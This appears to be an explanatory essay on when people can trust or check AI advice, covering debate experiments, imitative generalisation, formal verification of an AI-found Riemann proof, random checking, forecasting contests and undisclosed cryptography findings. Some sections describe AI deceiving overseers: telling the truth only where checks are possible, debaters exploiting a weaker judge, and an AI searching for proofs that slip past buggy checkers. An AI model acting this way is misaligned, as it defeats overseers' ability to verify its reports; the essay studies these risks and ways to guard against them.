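The consultant changed more minds than the debaters did, but about as often for the worse as for the better. It also left people much more confident, though their added confidence was not a sign that they had learned something.

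The improvement with debate was statistically significant, but it doesn't show that debate left people well informed. The debate group started with more wrong answers, so it had more to correct. Its final score was not far above the 50% that people would get by guessing, and it was only nine points above the consultancy group's, a gap that chance could easily produce in groups of this size.

Answers were more accurate when the researchers took participants' confidence into account or combined their answers. Of everyone who had read a debate on the subject they were judging, including those who later joined a discussion, 61% were right, compared with 74% of those who were at least 75% confident. When the researchers put people in groups of three and weighted their votes by confidence, 46% of groups had the right answer before the debate and 65% had it afterward. Discussion after the debate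 hardly improved accuracy.

AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that could be chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Most of these facts were probably in the better AI judges' training data, so the debaters had little to add.

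#### How large the capability gap was

The researchers describe the gap in their setting as one of general capability, because neither side had a private text. They chose a debater that ranked above the AI judges on general benchmarks, and assumed that people without expertise in the subjects were further behind. They didn't deliberately vary the gap or report how accurate the debater was on these questions. No outside expert checked the statements. The researchers acknowledge that the questions were simple in structure, and hard only because they required specialised facts.

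For many of these questions, the gap between people and the AI would probably close if people had all the facts. In one debate, an AI pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, while its opponent had to maintain that no reliable supersonic airliner existed. A few minutes online would have settled this, which is presumably why the researchers told participants not to look anything up. The gap was therefore closer to an information advantage than the label "capability" suggests, although the information came from the AI's training instead of a document.

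The result is more encouraging in one respect because participants learned something even though they couldn't verify a single quotation, perhaps by comparing the two accounts with facts they half remembered. But the experiment gives little evidence that people could judge a debate between AIs whose reasoning they couldn't follow.

### Knowledge drawn from more data than anyone can read

People can't look up everything an AI has learned the way they can look up when Concorde flew. It may have found a pattern across millions of medical records that appears in no textbook or single record. Quoting one record would prove almost nothing about the pattern, and nobody has time to read the rest.

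The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls knowledge of this kind inaccessible information if people have no reliable way of training the AI to report it. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* explains the idea by imagining a world that has machine learning but not Newton's physics. People train a model on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it accurately predicts the positions for many days ahead. They can check every prediction by looking at the sky. But when they ask the model what makes the planets move, they have no correct answer to compare its reply with. They can only reward explanations that are short and plausible, so they may end up with a model that is good at inventing plausible explanations.

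Christiano's other examples also pair something people can check with something they can't. You can find out what Alice will say but not what she is thinking, and what your bank statement shows but not, strictly, how much money you have. The hospital's AI has the same problem. Everyone will know within 30 days whether the patient came back, so its 40% estimates build up a track record. If it adds that she would do better in a nursing home, nobody can check that directly, because they will only see how she does in the place she goes to.

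A comment on the reply adds that a model could predict the planets well without having discovered Newton's laws, since people were predicting positions in the sky long before Newton. Even an honest model would then have no true explanation to give, so the user would have good predictions but little idea of when they would stop working.

#### Giving the overseer the AI's knowledge

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* proposes getting round the problem by letting the overseer learn what the AI has learned. Otherwise, according to the proposal, a model could easily deceive people with plans that look good to them but have serious negative consequences. In an interview with Filan (2021), Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, discussed the technique as an addition to debate.

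Instead of training an AI to answer questions directly, developers would have it search for a set of notes, in ordinary language, that sum up what the data teach. Roughly, the aim is to find the notes with the highest score, where

score = how probable people find the notes × how well people using them predict the known cases.

Suppose a hospital has a million old records. According to one set of notes, two drugs taken together damage the kidneys of older patients. According to another, patients admitted on a Tuesday get kidney damage. Before seeing the data, doctors give the first a one-in-100 chance of being true and the second one in a million. By coincidence, the Tuesday rule fits the records 50 times better, so an AI trained only to fit them might well pick it up. But once the doctors' estimates are included, the first set of notes is still more likely to be true, because 1/100 is 200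 times as large as 50/1,000,000.

A doctor who had read the winning notes could then answer new questions herself, including ones nobody knows the answer to. She would benefit from the million records while using her own judgement about what is plausible. This is much like Elga's advice to give the drunken forecaster's charts to a sober colleague.

In practice, the notes might be longer than anyone could read, so other AIs would have to predict what people would think of the notes, and debate could help people examine disputed parts. People are also bad at estimating how probable a complicated claim is before they see the evidence, and the method depends heavily on those estimates. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later discussion, finds the idea instructive but doesn't treat it as a complete plan, and says that more than a few details still needed working out.

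The reply to Christiano argues that nobody can tell an honest model from a merely plausible one from its inputs and outputs alone, so people have to understand how the model works inside or build it from parts they understand. Christiano answered that AI systems designed that way were performing far worse than those found by training, so he preferred to prepare for a world in which trained systems prevail.

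### Deferring to an AI that may be dishonest

The rules for deference described earlier are about what an adviser believes, whether its verdict replaces your reasons or is added to them. But you know only what the adviser tells you. If an AI might be misleading you, its stated estimate of 40% is evidence about its real estimate, and you have to decide how good that evidence is.

A small chance of dishonesty doesn't cancel a large advantage in accuracy. Suppose the AI is right on 90% of questions when it answers honestly and always wrong when it misleads the doctor, who is right on 70% by herself. It would have to mislead her on more than 22% of questions before she did better by ignoring it. However, this calculation treats every mistake as equally harmful. Honest errors occur more or less at random, while a dishonest adviser can choose to give false answers where they benefit it most and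 where she is least likely to notice.

An AI's track record may not reveal that it has learned to please the people who rate it. Such an AI could tell the truth whenever they can check and say whatever sounds best when they can't. Its record on questions with known answers would be the same as an honest AI's. Keeping a separate record for each kind of question doesn't help, because nobody can keep one for questions that nobody can check. On those questions, the person needs some other reason to defer.

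Random checks help when answers are expensive but not impossible to verify. If 5% of an AI's answers are false, checking 60 of them at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false answer. A hospital could pay a pharmacologist to research a random sample of the AI's claims about drugs. The AI mustn't be able to tell which answers will be checked, or it could be honest only about those. Checking doesn't help with questions the pharmacologist can't answer.

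How much an AI can mislead someone depends on where its advantage comes from. A doctor can look up a test result or add up a score herself. But if the AI says that a pattern in a million records shows that one drug is safer for this patient, she has to take its word for it, so it can mislead her about the very thing she consulted it for.

A second AI protects against deception only if it has no reason to join in. Khan and colleagues note that their debaters had been trained to be honest, and that debate might not work with deceptive models. Later attempts to train models through debate have had mixed results. Carro and colleagues cite one in which debaters became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the weaker AI that judged them, and another in which models trained through debate exploited flaws in the reward less than models trained with a standard method.

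## Mathematical results that can be checked without trusting the AI

Anyone can check some answers, whoever produced them. If an AI tells you that 8,051 is 83 times 97, you can multiply the two numbers yourself. You don't need to know whether the AI is honest, how often it has been right before or how it found the factors. A check can be reliable even if the method of finding answers isn't, so an AI that often guesses wrong is still useful if you can easily throw out its bad guesses. A good check also lets you accept a result from an AI whose knowledge you can't judge.

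Checking has gone furthest in mathematics, because people can break a proof into steps so small that a computer can verify each one.

### What a proof assistant checks

Lean is a proof assistant that dates to 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Mathematicians write definitions, statements and proofs in its programming language. Its core program, the kernel, checks that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Most projects build on Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that human experts have reviewed.

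A successful check shows that a particular formal statement follows from particular axioms. People still have to make sure that the statement matches what they meant, that the axioms are acceptable and that the checker works.

Even a short theorem can be stated incorrectly in Lean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The real theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The faulty version is about natural numbers, which include 0 in Lean, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean accepts the faulty version as a meaningful statement, but no proof of it will pass because it is false. A mistake that made the statement trivially true would do more harm, because an AI could prove it in one line and Lean would correctly accept the proof, even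 though it wouldn't establish the intended theorem.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude.

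Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, but no paper. Reading the code at one line a second, without sleeping, would take more than six months. Maier adds that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong, so a good record on easier problems would have been a weak reason to believe this claim. Mathematicians believed it within about a day because they could check it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on four grounds.

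| Question | What the communities found |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean? | It is Mathlib's own definition, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does it prove that exact statement? | Two independent tools matched Alpöge's theorem to Mathlib's statement |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it |

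The first question is the one that most needs human judgement. Mathlib's statement is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The exception for 1 is there because a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Mathematicians leave the zeta function undefined at 1, but Mathlib gives it an arbitrary value there, about −0.977. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, which goes through the statement clause by clause, retells the history from Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Loeffler's first version left out the exception, and two other mathematicians noticed. If the arbitrary value had been 0, that version would have been trivially false. Because the value isn't 0, the exception makes no difference, but it took experts to see that it might have. The mathematicians also settled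 the wording before Claude's proof existed, so nobody could have shaped it to suit the proof.

Alpöge's release proves four more theorems, including the same result for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Mathlib has no statements of these theorems, so readers had to examine the ones in the release. Even so, the five statements and the list of axioms take up only about 24 lines.

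The list of axioms matters because anyone writing in Lean can add new ones, including the theorem they are supposed to prove. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check on computers at the University of Waterloo. He compiled all 175,187 files, scanned them for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption, and confirmed that the five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He then ran every file through Lean's kernel again and used a second, independently written checker on the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems behind the results. He found no errors. When another team at Anthropic posted a 76,000-line version on 25 November, Rubinstein confirmed that it proved the same five statements and that six kernels accepted it.

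Rubinstein ran his checks with Claude Code, a version of Claude for programming, as did Andrew Sutherland at MIT. Both published what they ran, so anyone can repeat the checks without relying on Claude to assess its own work, and others would soon have discovered a false report. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives instructions. The fastest checker needs about 50 GB of memory and took under four minutes on 64 processor threads.

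The check shows that the hypothesis is true but doesn't explain why. Rubinstein has been writing a version for human readers, with help from several AI systems. The draft of 22 November is 265 pages and still rests on 13 assumptions that it doesn't prove. Lange complains that an unexplained diagnosis leaves a person with a belief she can't build on, and that partly applies here. Mathematicians can safely use the theorem in other proofs, but they can't yet use the ideas behind it.

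### When the checker has a bug

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. According to the conjecture, if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, the checker that Rubinstein later used. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the disproof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel and an unrelated one in a week-old copy of nanoda. De Moura, who created Lean, says his team had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

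In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson takes the episode as a reason to doubt the value of second checkers. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura replies that the false proof needed two separate bugs, and that an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. This is a fair defence of second checkers when errors are accidental, but it is weaker when an AI searches for anything that will pass, because the search could find errors that both checkers miss.

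Lean's developers responded by building con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that its method is sound. If standard set theory is consistent, the method can't accept a proof of something false. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both the checker and its proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner. Lean's original kernel checked that proof. Faults in the software that runs con-leche could still cause errors, so Breitner also produced a version in another programming language. Both versions accepted the Riemann proof. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has yet to see an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

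Very few of the people who now believe the Riemann hypothesis have run any of these programs. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman, in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), says he believes results verified in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He is right that this is still deference, but people who believe the result rely on a few programs that do a narrow job, and on many people who ran them separately and could have exposed a failure. They don't have to defer to Claude's understanding of number theory.

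### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that reported progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

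Xena reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code and that the three withdrawn ones did not, so nobody had formally checked them. This is very weak evidence that checking works, because all three withdrawals came from a single mistake, and a mistake placed at random would more likely than not have landed among the unchecked 55%. The better reason to trust the checked results is that Lean's kernel checks every step of a proof and would reject a step with a wrong sign.

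Some of the code also covers less than the paper it comes with. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an earlier OpenAI release, has a Lean certificate for each of its ten results. A reader of the larger collection has to look up which claim each piece of code proves, and rely on the model's record for any claims the code doesn't cover.

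The same question came up again in December. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes six papers about exotic spheres, four-dimensional shapes that match an ordinary sphere in one mathematical sense but not in a stricter one. The proof checker Lean accepted the proof that one exists, which is enough to refute the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, but the papers also claim that there are infinitely many.

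A formal proof can also differ from the written one. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that an AI translating an argument into Lean may change the argument until Lean accepts it. They show that the Lean proof for OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, doesn't follow the argument in the paper. This mismatch needn't cast doubt on a theorem whose formal statement is right, because some valid proof of it exists. But someone who wants to reuse a step from the written proof can't assume that Lean has checked that step.

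### Checking a claim piece by piece

Outside mathematics, the checker is often a person with limited time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, by Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, models this situation using ideas from interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying.

In the main example, an AI prepares a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser first writes her own list of requirements, such as that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap. She then draws a requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. One failed check is enough to reject the schedule. The AI can't influence which requirements she draws, whereas in a consultancy a dishonest AI can keep the judge away from the important passages. She may also ask follow-up questions,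 but the guarantee comes only from the random draws.

Suppose there are ten requirements and the schedule violates one. Each random check finds the violation with probability 1/10 and misses it with probability 9/10. After 29 independent checks, the chance of having missed it every time is

0.9²⁹ ≈ 4.7%.

So if she accepts a schedule only when all 29 pass, she will accept one like this less than 5% of the time, however the AI behaves.

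People also make mistakes when they check. Let c be the chance that the organiser carries out a check correctly, and q the chance that a false claim would pass a correct check, here 9/10. If the worst happens and every botched check passes, then a false claim passes with probability

1 − c(1 − q).

She therefore needs slightly more checks to reach the same 5%. The effect on true claims is much larger, because a faultless schedule has to pass every check, and she could misread a time in any of them and see a clash that isn't there. The table shows the worst case for both kinds of mistake.

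| Checks carried out correctly | Checks needed | Chance that a faultless schedule passes them all |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29 | 100% |
| 99% | 29 | 75% |
| 95% | 31 | 20% |
| 90% | 32 | 3% |

Fatigue makes this worse. If her reliability starts at 99% and drops by a tenth of a percentage point with each check, she needs 30 checks, and a faultless schedule passes only 47% of the time. The AI can also cause false alarms by citing the wrong record for a session that has no conflict. A review must therefore be long enough to keep out false claims but short enough to avoid rejecting too many true ones. If she is unreliable enough, no length meets both requirements.

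Much of this loss comes from the rule of rejecting a schedule at the first failure. An organiser who thinks she has found a clash would naturally look again. If she is right 99% of the time and her errors on the two looks are independent, looking again raises the number of checks she needs from 29 to 30, but it reduces the share of faultless schedules she rejects from 25% to about 0.3%.

With ten requirements, she would do better still to check each one once, which takes ten checks and misses nothing if she makes no mistakes. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc make the same point about a list of 100. At 90% reliability, she would need 332 random checks to reach the 5% target, while 100 checks would cover the whole list. Random checks are a poor way to find a single violation in a list of any length, because they often repeat requirements she has already checked.

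Random checks save work when many of the possible checks would reveal a single mistake. Suppose an AI has multiplied two large tables of numbers (matrices) and may have got one entry wrong. A test that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977 multiplies a random column of zeros and ones by the two original tables in turn, and separately by the AI's answer, then compares the results. If any entry in the answer is wrong, the results differ at least half the time, so five independent tests all miss the error at most once in 32. For tables of 1,000 rows and columns, the five tests take about 1.5% of the arithmetic needed to redo the multiplication. Whether random checking is practical therefore depends less on how clever the AI is than on whether someone has found a test that is this likely to catch a single error.

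Nobody has yet measured how well people carry out such reviews. The paper's simulations used only language models, with a weaker one challenging a stronger one's answers. On 198 hard science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of the stronger model's correct first answers unchanged and 15% of its wrong ones. On a harder exam, it accepted 25% of the correct ones and 32% of the wrong ones, so its acceptance there was not evidence that an answer was correct. When the stronger model was told to defend a wrong answer to the science questions, Haiku accepted it in 6% to 9% of cases. But Haiku chose its own challenges and could accept whenever it liked, instead of following the paper's rules, so these figures are closer to the results on consultancy than to a test of the theory.

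### Advice outside mathematics

Some advice is easy to check. Suppose the hospital's AI drafts next month's rota for the ward's nurses. The rules are that nobody works a morning after a night shift, every shift has at least two senior nurses, and nobody works during booked leave. A spreadsheet can test the whole rota against these rules in a second, so the staff don't need to know how the AI produced it. But a rota could satisfy all three rules and still give one nurse every weekend, so people have to decide whether the rules cover everything they want, just as they have to decide whether a formal statement in mathematics expresses what they mean.

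Software is a mixed case. In *I checked Clojure's core with Lean and differential testing*, Yamashita (2026) examined the core of Clojure, a long-established programming language. He modelled some of its arithmetic in Lean and tested other parts by comparing Clojure's results with those of a second, established library on the same operations. He found 17 bugs for which he could find no earlier report. One central data structure showed no mismatches in three million test operations. That suggests a failure rate below about one in a million for operations like the ones he tried, but it isn't a proof, and the bugs he found were in separate code around that structure. Tests of an AI-written program can likewise justify a good deal of trust in it, but only for the kinds of input they cover.

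The AI's estimate that the ward doctor's patient has a 40% chance of readmission can't be checked this way. The doctor can confirm the blood test and look up the research on the two drugs, and a mistake in either would be a good reason to doubt the estimate. But if both are correct, no fixed rules lead from them to 40% rather than 30%. Waiting to see what happens to the patient won't show whether the estimate was right either, since the patient could easily come back if the true chance were 20%, or stay well if it were 60%. Only the outcomes of many similar patients can test such estimates, so the doctor still has to rely on the AI's track record.

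## Fresher and private information in forecasting and cryptography

A forecasting contest scores hundreds of estimates against what happened, whereas one patient's outcome can't show whether a 40% estimate was right. The contest's questions also have dates, so researchers can work out what a forecaster could have known when she answered. This helps them tell whether an AI predicts well because it has newer facts or because it makes better use of facts everybody has.

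### People against bots

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests in which professional forecasters and AI systems (bots) answer the same questions about future events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. The table gives the bots' average points per question relative to the professionals, where 0 is a tie.

| Contest | Bots' score against the professionals |
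|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result is a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than 90% of the time. But only the team of the best bots tied, while a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points. Four of the ten professionals also individually beat every bot. Adding weaker bots makes a team's forecasts worse, and averaging does little to correct this if the bots share errors, as Spiro found that language models do.

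Metaculus' *FutureEval* describes forecasting as a test of information retrieval, world modelling and judgement under uncertainty, but a single score combines all three. A bot with mediocre judgement that reads 200 articles could score the same as a professional with better judgement who reads ten. Someone who has already read the 200 articles should defer to that bot less than the equal scores suggest.

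The same difficulty affects a claim about superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up with them on the institute's own benchmark. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) points out that on some questions, forecasters receive the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. If a ticket that pays $1 costs 30 cents, the market's forecast is about 30%. Among forecasters with enough finished questions to test, 442 did worse than they would have by copying the price.

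None of the 527 forecasters reliably did better than the price after a correction for testing so many. Without that correction, about 26 of them would pass an ordinary 5% test by luck even if all were only as good as the price. The two that came closest were an AI system and the median of the superforecasters' answers. On these questions, parity between the best people and the best AI may therefore mean only that neither made the already good price they were given much worse. A user who can see the price has little reason to prefer an AI forecast based on it.

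But a forecaster can be worse than the market and still be useful. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) presents an AI system that was less accurate than the consensus in busy prediction markets, but its forecasts differed enough that combining them with the consensus gave better forecasts than the consensus alone.

### Bias, information and noise

The model by Satopää and colleagues offers a way to divide up a contest score. Imagine adding up every clue for and against an event, including clues that nobody has yet. Call the total Z, and suppose the event happens if Z is above zero. A forecaster has her own total, F, from the clues she has noticed and some irrelevant ones she has mistaken for clues. Then

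information = covariance of F and Z

noise = variance of F − covariance of F and Z

bias = average of F − average of Z.

The model fixes the variance of Z at 1, so information ranges from 0 for someone who knows nothing to 1 for someone who knows everything. It also assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own noise and bias, since they would otherwise correct for them. A noisy forecaster therefore treats irrelevant clues as relevant and gives probabilities that are too extreme.

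Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to forecasts from a tournament that US intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015, using those made 30 days before each outcome. The organisers had assigned people at random to receive training in probabilistic reasoning or to work in teams. Each year they also put the most accurate 2% together as superforecasters. The last three columns show the estimated reduction in the Brier score from each kind of improvement, as a share of the less accurate group's score.

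| Groups compared | Brier scores | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained and trained individuals | 0.21 and 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Trained individuals and trained teams | 0.19 and 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Trained teams and superforecasters | 0.14 and 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |
| Untrained individuals and superforecasters | 0.19 and 0.08 | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

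The training was meant to reduce biases, such as ignoring how often similar events happen, but it worked almost entirely by reducing noise. Lower noise also accounts for about half of the superforecasters' estimated lead over untrained individuals. The events in that comparison happened about 20% of the time, so answering 20% to every question would have scored about 0.16, better than the untrained individuals' 0.19. Those individuals had some useful information, but their noise and bias worsened their scores more than the information improved them.

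Much of the best human forecasters' edge was therefore probably closer to a procedure advantage than to special insight or early news. The estimates depend on the model, though, and some of what it counts as noise could be systematic effects that it leaves out.

Turtel and colleagues, including Satopää, later applied the model to the AI forecasters they had trained with different reward formulas. The table compares two of these forecasters with the untrained original. The percentages again show how much each factor lowered the Brier score.

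| Reward used in training | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 5.75% | 3.70% | 0.44% |
| Logarithmic score | 6.06% | 1.29% | 2.60% |

Every version of the AI received the same news summaries for each question, so the 3.70% can't have come from newer facts. The AI had learned to get more out of the same articles, which is a knowledge advantage even though it falls under information in the model. A user who had read all the articles might still have reason to defer to it. The same contrast between information and noise appeared when the researchers repeated the training three times under each formula. They haven't yet compared the AI's profile with that of human forecasters.

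A user can reduce the noise in an AI's forecasts by asking the same question several times and taking the median answer. With five answers, this lowered the untrained model's Brier score by about 4%, from 0.187 to 0.179, and the two trained versions' scores by between 2% and 3%.

### Giving models the same news

Another way to isolate the effect of information is to keep the model the same and change what it can read. In the spring 2026 contest, Metaculus ran eleven bots on one model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search setups. Their scores were so close that chance could explain the differences.

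The reverse test gives different models the same search tool. Braintrust (2026), a company that sells software for testing AI, compared how accurately several models answered questions. The best and worst were about 48 percentage points apart without search, and less than 6 points apart with it. Most of the original gap apparently came from differences in what the models could remember. Some of the narrowing may also have occurred because search made some questions easy for all the models.

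Searching more widely added much less. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 3.2 points and DeepSeek V4 gained 2.4, while two other models showed no clear difference. Changing the search provider raised GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy by 3.66 points.

These gains don't carry over directly to forecasting. A search can find the winner of yesterday's election but only polls for next month's. The bots running DeepSeek-R1 all had some way to search, and their similar scores suggest that once a bot has a reasonable search tool, a user shouldn't give its forecasts much more weight for using a different one. Because every bot could search, the scores don't show that news is useless for forecasting.

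### Training cut-offs and leaked outcomes

A language model's training cut-off is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) lists cut-offs of October 2023 for GPT-4o and August 2025 for GPT-5.4. A model that can't search is at an information disadvantage on anything after its cut-off, however well it reasons.

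Researchers who don't want to wait for events often test models on questions whose answers are already known. If an event happened before the model's training cut-off, the model may have learned the outcome. If it happened later, a search tool may find it. Filtering out newer pages doesn't fully prevent this, because somebody may have updated an old page after the event.

Leaked outcomes can make an AI look better at forecasting than it is. Suppose an AI is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions when it doesn't know the outcome, and it has already seen the outcome of one question in five. It will score 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 100% = 76%. A user who relies on that score will defer too much on questions about the future, where the AI is still right only 70% of the time.

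Turtel and colleagues guarded against leaks by giving the AI only articles published before a set date and taking the outcome from later ones. Their questions came from news between July 2024 and January 2026, after the model's June 2024 cut-off, so it couldn't have learned the outcomes in its original training.

A late training cut-off can help a model forecast even if no outcomes leak to it. FutureSearch, which tests AI research tools on past questions, looked for signs that outcomes had leaked to Claude Opus 5 and found none in a sample of its search queries. Many of the model's wins came from correctly predicting that something wouldn't happen by a deadline, which suggests research skill. But its training data ended closer to the questions' dates than the data of some rivals, the earliest of which ended in June 2025. Its training data therefore covered more of the background to the news,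 which could have helped it search for the right things.

That advantage is real but temporary. By the following winter, the same model would have to search for the kind of background its training data once supplied, and a newer model might not. A user choosing between two models should therefore compare their training cut-offs as well as their scores, especially if the models were tested months ago.

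A model can seem to predict well just because it favors certain answers. In the study of scientific forecasting, one model got 93% of the original yes-or-no questions right but only 9% of the altered versions, apparently because it nearly always said yes. Its accuracy after correcting for this habit was 45%, slightly worse than guessing. In the same study, Llama 3.3's date guesses clustered around mid-2025, which would look like good forecasting for any discovery made then.

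Contests about future events, like the one Wilson reports, avoid leaked outcomes because the events haven't happened yet when contestants forecast them. But these contests are slow, and the models in them may be out of date by the time the results arrive.

### Opening the source

An advantage from a newer fact often disappears when the user reads the source, as with the hour-old blood test. If the result leads the doctor to raise her estimate from 20% to 35%, the remaining five-point gap with the AI's 40% reflects a difference in judgement or something else the AI knows. To decide how much weight to give that gap, she would need a record of how accurate she and the AI each were when both had the same results. If another result arrives this evening and only the doctor has seen it, she has the information advantage.

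A link to a source doesn't guarantee that the source supports the claim. One question that Turtel and colleagues used was whether a summit between India and Russia would confirm a new payment system, ready for use, by 15 January 2026. The news summaries for it included an article about plans to link the two countries' payment systems, but the article gave no timetable. An AI could cite this article to support a high probability, and a reader would have to check it against the exact question to notice that it didn't settle whether the system would be ready in time. True quotations can also mislead by leaving things out, as in the debate experiments where the judge couldn't read the story.

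Checking every citation takes time, but checking none is risky when there are many. If each of ten citations had a 10% chance of not supporting its claim, and the failures were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be about 65%. To save time, the user can ask for the estimate again in separate conversations, leaving out a different fact each time, and then check the source for the fact whose removal changes the estimate most. If the source doesn't support that fact, she should use the estimate that left it out.

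### Findings that the public can't examine

Sometimes there is no public source to check. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. It urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods.

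The public therefore had to judge the claim by who made it and what they did about it. Two discoveries are better evidence than one, and they would help confirm each other if both companies had found the same weakness, but the companies didn't say that they had. If they found different ones, each discovery rests on one company's work and whatever checks outsiders have made. The companies also issued a joint statement and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, so the statement doesn't count as two independent reports.

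Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had by then confirmed the discovery that the NSA described. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse worked for neither company and knew more than the public did, so his statement is the strongest outside support for the claim. But the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and Martin doesn't report whether British experts checked the mathematics themselves or relied on the American assessment.

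Even the headline of Martin's article could mislead someone who read nothing else. The "Anthropic research" in the headline, published that Monday, was a theoretical quantum attack on the newer standards. Whitehouse meant only that the new discovery was separate from that work; Anthropic could still have made it. Two days later, the joint statement identified the companies' discoveries as the ones in the NSA's warning. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets.

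The evidence that the weaknesses exist is better than the evidence about how serious they are. Both companies said they would make their own move to the new standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. Moving early is expensive, which suggests the weaknesses are real, although outsiders will have to see whether the companies do it. The companies and governments that said the public faces no immediate threat all had reasons to prevent a panic. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*, takes the joint statement as a strong sign that no collapse of encryption is imminent. That is a reasonable reading, and Whitehouse also said he didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. But nobody outside the small group with access can estimate how long an attack would take or how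 soon somebody else will find one.

Most people don't need those details to decide what to do. According to Whitehouse, post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic, and people who use reputable services and automatic updates will get the rest without doing anything. A company that runs its own systems has a harder decision. The new standards rely on different mathematics, so switching to them should help whichever older algorithm is weak. The NCSC has kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, while the two AI companies are moving years earlier. Without knowing which algorithms are affected, a company can't tell whether it needs to hurry, so it has to choose between these timelines.

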